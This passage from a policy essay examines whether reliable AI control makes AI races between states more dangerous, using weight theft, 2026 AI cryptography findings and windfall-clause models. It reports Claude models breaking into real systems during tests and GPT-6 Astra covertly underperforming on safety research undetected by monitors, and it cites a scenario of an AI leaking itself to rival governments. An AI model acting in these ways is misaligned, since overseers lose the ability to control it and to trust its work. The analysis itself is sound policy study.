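A lead can also end if someone copies the AI. A model stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called its weights, so a thief who copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, mentions in his chapter of the collection a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a reported theft of trade secrets from Google.

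Reliable control makes theft more attractive, because a stolen obedient AI might serve the thief as well as it served its builder, while a stolen uncontrollable AI would be as dangerous to the thief as it was to its builder. Suppose a stolen copy is worth 40 to a state if it stays under control and -20 if it escapes, and half of all attempts at theft succeed. If the chance of control is 50%, an attempt is worth 5 on average. If control is certain, it is worth 20. A spying operation that cost 10 would therefore make sense only if control were certain.

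The AI might not obey everyone who had a copy. Its builder could train it to refuse strangers, but a thief who had the weights could try to retrain it. An AI that resisted such retraining might also resist its builder's corrections, and an owner must be able to correct an AI to control it reliably. The builder would have a better defence if the AI's obedience depended on something the thief hadn't taken, such as a separate monitoring system. But the thief might then run a dangerous AI without knowing it, which would put everyone at risk.

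A thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen AI. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states close behind the United States. If the advantage came from running millions of copies at once, a rival with one-tenth of the computing power would have an equally clever AI but could run far fewer copies of it.

Control can also protect a lead. An owner could trust an obedient AI to find and repair weaknesses in the owner's security. The AI also would not help rivals against the owner's wishes. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence resisting its owner might send copies of its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world.

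If AI systems remained easy to steal, countries would have less incentive to finish first. In the earlier example based on the RAND model, both countries raced once reliable control had lowered the shared cost to 20 and widened the first-mover gap to 140. If theft halved that gap, the gain from accelerating would fall from 28 to 14, and both countries could again choose not to race. A rival might prefer to come second. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China could be a "fast follower", letting American companies make the breakthroughs and then using espionage to obtain the results. China would then have little reason to attack projects it hoped to copy.

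But a lead that may soon disappear puts pressure on its owner to use it quickly. A government that expected thieves to copy its AI within a year would have a reason to seek whatever military or political gains it could before then. It would probably also make its work more secret, which would leave its rivals less sure how far ahead it was.

### Whether faster progress would make the race safer

Kreps thinks the uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself. States can't tell what their rivals' systems can do or what those rivals intend, so they may assume the worst. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. A quicker transition would shorten the uncertain period. AGI might then make crises easier to manage by helping leaders predict how a rival would interpret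 a blockade or sanctions.

Her argument assumes that governments can track each other's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that a state betting on a temporary lead might prefer secrecy, and that disclosing more than a rival could put a state at a disadvantage. The threat of theft increases that risk. Brundage also argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, so a faster race might mean more accidents and less openness.

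A fast transition could also undermine Fearon's argument, because his countermeasures preserve deterrence only if rivals have time to see a threat and respond. A transition short enough to spare rivals years of uncertainty might be too short for them to build new submarines or disperse their missiles. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave plenty of time. Brundage, in the same collection, forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

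The forecasts Kreps hopes for would also require reliable control, since leaders could hardly trust a system that might deceive them. Even then, an AI that obeyed Washington would not reassure Beijing. Kreps responds that each country could build its own system and agree with others on common methods for testing and comparing the results. This seems workable for predicting the effects of sanctions, but it would be much harder for judging how close each side is to a decisive advantage, which is the question that matters most in a race.

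### When the advantage is modest or only feared

If an obedient AI brought only a modest advantage, losing the race would be much less frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the losers could still catch up and could together prevent the winner from dominating them. They also doubt such a contest would count as a race, since it would have no clear finish line. The winner might still gain great wealth, better conventional weapons and perhaps some disputed territory. These are reasons to compete, but few governments would accept a serious risk of catastrophe for them.

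However, leaders may act on a belief in a decisive advantage that doesn't exist. Pimpale expects governments to respond before anyone has built the systems he describes. They might enlarge their arsenals, give themselves less time to decide on a launch, or target the chip industry their rivals depend on. Similarly, Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences that could not have stopped its existing missiles.

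Such fears would be hard to dispel. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that current methods of measuring them are often wrong. Two governments could therefore both expect to win a war, or both think they were about to lose their deterrent.

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race poses three dangers to the United States: a Chinese victory, a war, and the loss of human control over the AI. A Chinese victory would do less harm if the winner gained only a modest advantage. Reliable control would largely prevent the AI from escaping. But the danger of war, including preventive attack, would remain as long as leaders believed that a rival was about to become dominant.

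It is also unclear whether China shares the American view of what winning the race would bring. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the same level of secrecy and technology controls as in the nuclear arms race, and they find that China doesn't obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". American policy has been inconsistent too, with the government repeatedly loosening its controls on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a secret Chinese programme might leave few public traces, but it counts against treating a Chinese race as certain. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

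Proof of reliable control could add to that pressure. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might now doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use an AGI built by an American company. If the company showed publicly that its AI obeyed, it would reassure people who feared an accident but also remove one of China's reasons not to worry about an American lead.

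## The cryptography findings of 2026: AI results as a strategic asset

Nobody has yet built an AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, but in 2026 AI models produced results valuable enough for the American government to take a close interest in who could see them. The results concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets computers verify each other's identity. Most cryptography relies on problems that experts believe no attacker can solve in a reasonable time. A cryptographic system has a weakness if the problem it relies on is easier to solve than experts thought.

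### What the companies found and whom they told

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

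The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

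Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed part of this account. He said the discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". His agency has kept its timetable, under which the most important British systems should switch by the end of 2030. He added that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

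### The government's response

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States and advises on protecting the country's most sensitive networks. A weakness in widely used cryptography matters to both jobs because it could let the agency read a rival's messages and also expose American messages to that rival.

VandeHei reports that the companies and the Trump administration had discussed the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that their work on the relevant mathematics was going much faster than expected. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. According to The New York Times, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

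Accounts differ on how far the companies complied. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them paused. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, two unnamed sources say all three did. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

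The same sources said the NSA was considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The American government has often demanded clearances for secret government work, but rarely for theoretical science.

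In public, the government concentrated on defence. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. In a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

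That practice can keep a secret weakness valuable for years after everyone has stopped using the affected algorithm. Once a country switches to new cryptography, a weakness in the old kind won't expose its new messages, but a state with a large archive of intercepted traffic could still use the weakness on messages it has already recorded.

The public warning gave up some of the discovery's possible intelligence value, since Chinese and Russian engineers could read it and switch algorithms too. This counts against the idea that the government wanted the weaknesses mainly as a weapon. It doesn't rule out some offensive use, because officials have not named the algorithms and rivals may take years to replace them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the official process for weighing secrecy against public safety is biased.

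### Whether anyone can keep such a discovery

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research in which experts tried to break each other's systems. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, an adversary may find the same weakness without the potential victims knowing about it.

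Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quoted her in their joint statement have their own reasons to want fewer restrictions. But the case gives her argument some support. Two companies found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same with a model of similar ability. Soghoian reached a similar conclusion about the NSA's plans and told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

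The third company might not need long. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this one field. The comparison is rough, because the 90 days refer to the models' general ability. A Chinese laboratory would also have to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and no public evidence shows whether any is doing so.

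Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. He treated encryption as a special case, so his remarks don't imply that he would accept the same rules for other AI research.

The disagreement depends largely on how likely a rival is to make the discovery without help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival that knows of the weakness before the United States has changed its cryptography would do 100 units of harm. If American laboratories do the research, the warning they provide halves that harm, but a rival that doesn't find the weakness itself has a 20% chance of stealing the finding.

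| Chance that the rival finds the weakness itself | Expected harm if American laboratories pause | Expected harm if they continue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14 |
| 17% | 17 | 17 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 |

In this example, a pause helps only if the rival's chance of succeeding alone is below about 17%. Better security at the laboratories would lower that threshold, and if theft were impossible, continuing would always be the better defence. The calculation leaves out anything the United States might gain by using the weakness, which would be another reason to continue.

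A third option is to let the research continue in secret under government supervision, as the request for a small team implies. This would keep some of the early warning while reducing the risk of theft. But it would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, since American AI companies employ experts from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

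### How much control the owners had

The findings went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which could trade, sell, publish or suppress them. Nobody has reported that a model leaked the results, hid them from its owner or sent them to a rival. The companies' control over the findings gave the government a reason to approach them. If the results had gone elsewhere, they would have created a security problem instead of an asset for the companies.

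This is weaker evidence of reliable control than it may appear. Mathematics is unusual because experts can check a result without trusting whoever produced it. A state could therefore profit from an untrustworthy AI in this field, as long as the AI handed over at least some of the weaknesses it found. The companies also can't be sure from these results alone that their models reported everything.

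The companies' freedom to decide also shrank quickly. They held the findings first but soon had to consult the government about publication and, according to the reports, stop their own research at its request. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". He also reminded the companies of their commitments under the White House Accord, which has no penalties. The NSA seems to have had considerable influence even without penalties. VandeHei describes its scrutiny of unreleased models as something like a secret regulatory regime, under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

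In the simplest models of a race, the state that benefits from the AI also owns it. Here a private company owned the AI, and the state wanted a say in how to use its results. The first look that the NSA is considering would let the government learn of results shortly before everyone else, including other American companies. An obedient AI makes this arrangement more useful because the government can count on the company to have the results it asks for.

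The case does not show that reliable control causes races. The companies disclosed the weaknesses to their government, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used them against a rival. None of the companies, officials or critics quoted here presents the findings as proof of a link between control and racing. The reported request was for a pause, the opposite of what a simple account of racing would predict.

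In the Leuven model, however, a leader may pause because it fears a disaster that would harm everyone. American officials apparently worried that a rival would steal the work, so their restraint came from competition with China. A government with this motive might resume the research as soon as it trusted the laboratories' security, even if China had promised nothing. The pause also covered only cryptography and left the companies free to keep building more capable models.

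The secrecy may matter more for future races than the pause. If VandeHei is right, the public learned in December of discussions that began in the summer. Foreign intelligence services may have known earlier, but an agreement that relied on published test results would not have revealed the discoveries. A rival that learns of one such delay has reason to wonder what else American laboratories have found.

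### Two cases in which owners did not get what they wanted

Other events in 2026 showed AI systems serving their owners badly. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four such cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

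The models were pursuing their assigned tasks and had not rejected their instructions, but their owner's mistake had let them act where it did not want them to. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was also inadvertent, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

The second case is less visible and in some ways more troubling. In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

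The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. An owner can respond to a refusal by explaining or changing the task, or by using another system. Here the owner received poor work that looked like an honest attempt, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

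According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the break-ins led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. The cryptography findings led the government to consider who should be allowed to hold the results. This difference is roughly what one would expect if unreliable AI worries everyone while useful results attract competition. But two episodes can't establish a pattern, and the American government also wanted some limits on research in the cryptography case.

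### What such failures cost a military or intelligence user

An army that used AI to attack computer networks would need the AI to stay on target. A break-in at the wrong place could reveal the army's methods, damage an ally's systems or provoke a nuclear power during a crisis. Suppose an operation is worth 10 if the AI stays within its limits and −200 if it does not. With a 2% chance of straying, the operation is worth 5.8 on average. With a 10% chance, it is worth −11, and a sensible commander would cancel it. The operation breaks even when the chance of straying is just under 5%.

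These invented figures assume a user who cares about unintended damage. A government that wanted only to cause disruption, or thought it could deny responsibility, might rate the harm from straying far below 200 and use the same AI anyway. Doubt about control therefore restrains a cautious military more than a reckless one.

Covert underperformance would be harder to allow for. OpenAI measured it on research tasks, and its figures may not apply to military work. But if ethical doubts cause the drop in performance, espionage and weapons design seem likely to raise them too. A user could run the same task on several systems and compare the answers, though this would take more time and computing power and would help less if the systems shared the same doubts. Hiding the purpose of a task might avoid the problem, but it would also withhold information the AI needed to do the task well.

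In cryptography, this kind of failure would hurt a defender more than an attacker. An attacker needs only one weakness and can test whether it works. A defender needs evidence that no weakness exists, and an AI's failure to find one is poor evidence if the AI may not have tried. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30% chance that one of its codes has a weakness its AI is able to find. If the AI always searches properly and reports what it finds, an answer of "none" lowers that chance to zero. If the AI withholds three findings in eight, a proportion taken from the gap in OpenAI's test, the same answer lowers the chance only to about 14%.

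Reliable control would therefore be valuable to a state that mainly wanted to protect its own networks, and somewhat less so to one that wanted to break into others'. But defenders may not need to trust the AI as much. Goldwasser sees the new AI tools as an opportunity to discover fundamental limits on what it takes to break a code. If an AI could prove such a limit, experts could check the proof just as they check an attack, and the agency would no longer have to trust the AI's claim that it had looked for attacks.

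## Prize-sharing agreements: what would offset the stronger incentive

Anthropic and OpenAI could decide who saw their cryptography findings. Reliable control would let the winner of an AI race keep far more to itself, which strengthens the incentive to win. The most direct way to weaken that incentive is to promise the loser a share of the prize before anyone has won.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of its profits if AI makes them enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that annual profits count as a windfall at about 1% of the world's economic output. They illustrate the idea with rates that work like income tax brackets:

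| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits within this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about 10% of those profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% band.

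The promise is cheap at first because a windfall is unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year, but the expected cost today is about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

The money would go to humanity at large, since the main aims were to reduce inequality and help people who lost their jobs. A rival would benefit only as one recipient among many. Recent plans also aim to benefit the public. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, report that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that OpenAI is exploring ways to share profits. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield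 Half Ownership to Public* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and putting that stock in a sovereign wealth fund. Such plans might reduce what one American company gains by beating another, but they give China little reason to slow down.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 forum post, argues that a windfall clause could make winning more attractive if it let managers choose where the money went. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that has promised to give away half its profits. The executive's own share falls from 10% of the profits to 5%, but the executive may also get to direct the other 50% to favoured political causes. The post proposes that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance. A commenter replied that the original proposal already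 involved trusts outside the company's control, but the post's author knew of no company that had set one up.

### When companies would sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a windfall clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams give up safety to gain speed. In their main example, two companies know each other's capabilities. A company gets 1 if it wins safely, 0.5 if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

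The next table, calculated from their formulas, assumes that a company would value the whole prize at 0.75 if it went to good causes.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.65 |
| All | 0% | 0.75 |

With a full pledge, winning is worth no more than losing, so neither company cuts corners. Each can then count on 0.75, more than the 0.58 it would expect from racing. A company that disliked the chosen causes enough to value the donated prize at less than 0.58 would refuse a full pledge. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no company pays alone.

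They find that companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. For example, if each company considered a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, its expected payoff without a clause would be only 0.29, and it would accept a full pledge to causes it liked much less.

Reliable control makes the race less dangerous, which leaves the leader with less to gain from signing a prize-sharing agreement. This is a problem if the agreement is meant to offset the effect of control. Suppose a company knows it is ahead, and its lead lets it win with 60% safety. By signing a clause that pledges about 47% of the prize, it could make its rival less eager, win with complete safety and raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.88. If its lead already allowed 95% safety, the best clause would raise its payoff only from 0.95 to 0.98. If it were already completely safe, signing would lower its payoff.

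In the model, that safety comes from the size of the lead, but a leader with reliable control would face much the same choice. A prize-sharing agreement would therefore be easier to get signed before control is solved. O'Keefe and colleagues also want companies to sign early, because the promise is expensive for a company that expects a windfall.

### Sharing knowledge instead of money

Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, considers a deal between a leading state and a laggard. In the paper's scenario, each AI discovery brings ordinary economic benefits and has some chance of being a breakthrough that wins the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

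Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, they go back to competing. The leader becomes certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. Both face a lower risk of accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

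Whether the deal holds depends on how much ordinary AI advances are worth and how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are worth more, it may keep competing however far behind it is, and the deal may then require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a gap of three or more, the leader isn't worried enough to share anything.

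Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in the same example from 4 to 1 per period, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share in order to avoid one. Reliable control might therefore help by making defeat worse. But it would also make accidents rarer, which would weaken another of the leader's reasons to share, the fear that the laggard will cause an accident. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

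The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, and in some cases only payment works. In other cases payment fails because the leader keeps pulling ahead until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and then the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement.

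Stafford and Trager also find that the deal can survive even when the leader can't detect secret research. Cheating is less tempting when the breakthrough is probably far away or when accidents are likely and severe. Neither condition would hold late in a race between states with well-controlled AI.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted the treaty only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without such weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building them within a decade. The final treaty promised these countries access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

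It is hard to tell how much the treaty itself discouraged countries from seeking nuclear weapons, because some also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The most important weakness in the comparison with AI is that the treaty let both superpowers keep their arsenals, whereas a similar deal over superintelligence would require China or the United States to let its main rival win.

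### How large the loser's share must be

Tan proposes that the winner share the prize directly with the loser, and cites the windfall clause as a way to do this. Tan calls the clause a treaty mechanism, although O'Keefe and colleagues designed it mainly for companies.

The right size for the second mover's share of the prize, S, depends on the aim, which could be to remove the gain from being first or to remove the "suicide region", in which players race even though the winner expects to lose heavily. The next table applies Tan's formulas to the same invented numbers as before: a prize V of 100, a deployment cost I of 10 and a shared loss D of 1,000.

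| Chance of control | S needed to remove the gain from being first | S needed to remove the suicide region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 |

The middle column shows the share S at which the gain from leading, (1 − 2S)πV − I, is zero, where π is the chance of control. This share is a little under half because only the leader bears the cost of deploying. As control improves, that cost shrinks relative to the expected prize, so the required share rises. The expected transfer rises much faster, from 20 to about 42, because the winner is more likely to have a prize to share.

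The last column uses Tan's own formula,

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

At this share, the leader deploys only when a planner who counted both sides' losses would also deploy. The required share falls as accidents become less likely and reaches zero with perfect control. Negotiators who cared only about preventing a ruinous race could therefore conclude that sharing was no longer necessary, even though being first would be worth 90 more than being second.

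A smaller share could still help if both sides can hold back. With a 0.95 chance of control, their game is a prisoner's dilemma without sharing. It becomes a coordination game if the loser's share is above about 0.37, because deploying alone is then worth less than both holding back.

Under a windfall clause, the winner would have to give away much more, because the winner also benefits from money given to humanity. If both sides valued the donations equally, removing the gain from being first would require the winner to give away 80% of the prize when the chance of control is 0.5, and 89% when it is 0.95. O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates never exceed 50%.

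Sharing money may also not be enough. If the harm of subjugation to the loser were 200, as in the earlier example, even receiving the whole prize would not make second place as good as first. The winner would have to share power over the AI or give the loser some protection against it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause distributes profits but leaves control of the AI in private hands.

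### Making the winner liable

Tan's other remedy is a financial penalty for unsafe deployment. A developer would deposit money with an independent party before deploying its AGI, and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would apply whether or not the AI caused any harm, since nobody could collect the money after human extinction.

Tan's formula doesn't quite match this description because it multiplies the penalty by the chance that control fails. That is why a penalty of 100 had little effect in the earlier example when the chance of control was 0.95. If an uncertified developer always lost its deposit, the gain of 85 would become a loss of 15, so the penalty would deter the developer even when control was good.

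But a developer with a certificate would get its deposit back and keep the whole gain of 85. As control improved, more developers would qualify for one. The penalty would discourage careless deployment, but it would not stop a race to be the first with a certified AGI. Tan therefore wants to combine liability with prize-sharing, and adds that both sides would need a way to monitor each other.

### Binding a winner

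The main objection to all these agreements is that a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that this problem arises even when the winner is a company. A firm that owed money under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might defeat lawsuits, exploit loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges.

They suggest choosing courts with wide reach and reliable enforcement, giving the recipients an ownership stake in the company, and making the company pay their legal fees. The recipients could also get access to any AI that would help the company in court. But the recipients would have to trust that AI, and if the company reliably controls it, it might be working for the company.

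A company might not need unusual power to escape its promise. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, argues that breaking the promise would usually be cheaper than keeping it. A court might consider a future windfall too speculative to justify large damages, or the company might sell its technology to a buyer that never signed the agreement. Proposed improvements include having a panel of experts assess the damages and promising a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more likely to enforce delivery of something unique.

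These measures could work against a company in a country with strong courts, but they offer little protection against a state that can overpower every other state, the case that matters most in Tan's model. China would have the same reason to distrust a signed agreement as to distrust Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits after an American victory.

Bova and colleagues argue that a windfall clause is credible because companies rarely want to withdraw as they learn who is ahead. This argument only covers the period before anyone wins, and they concede that the winner may refuse to pay afterwards. They reply that companies have a strong incentive to find ways to commit themselves, because all of them gain from a safer race. But that incentive doesn't mean a way to commit exists.

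Stafford and Trager's deal is self-enforcing only while the laggard can threaten to resume the race. Their model ends at the breakthrough, so it includes no reason for the winner to keep sharing afterward. The laggard would at least keep the knowledge it had already received, which is an advantage over a promise of future profits.

Doubt that the winner will keep its promise matters more when control is reliable. Suppose the two sides agree to split the prize equally. With Tan's numbers, this removes the gain from being first only if they think the winner is at least 80% likely to share when the chance of control is 50%, and at least 89% likely when that chance is 95%. But reliable control would make it easier for the winner to refuse, because an obedient AI would help its owner break the agreement.

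An AI designed to honour the agreement even against its owner's orders could solve this problem. It would resemble Friederich's AGI that nobody commands, and its owner would have to give up some control before the race ended. The rival would also have to inspect the AI closely enough to know the owner had kept no secret way to change it.
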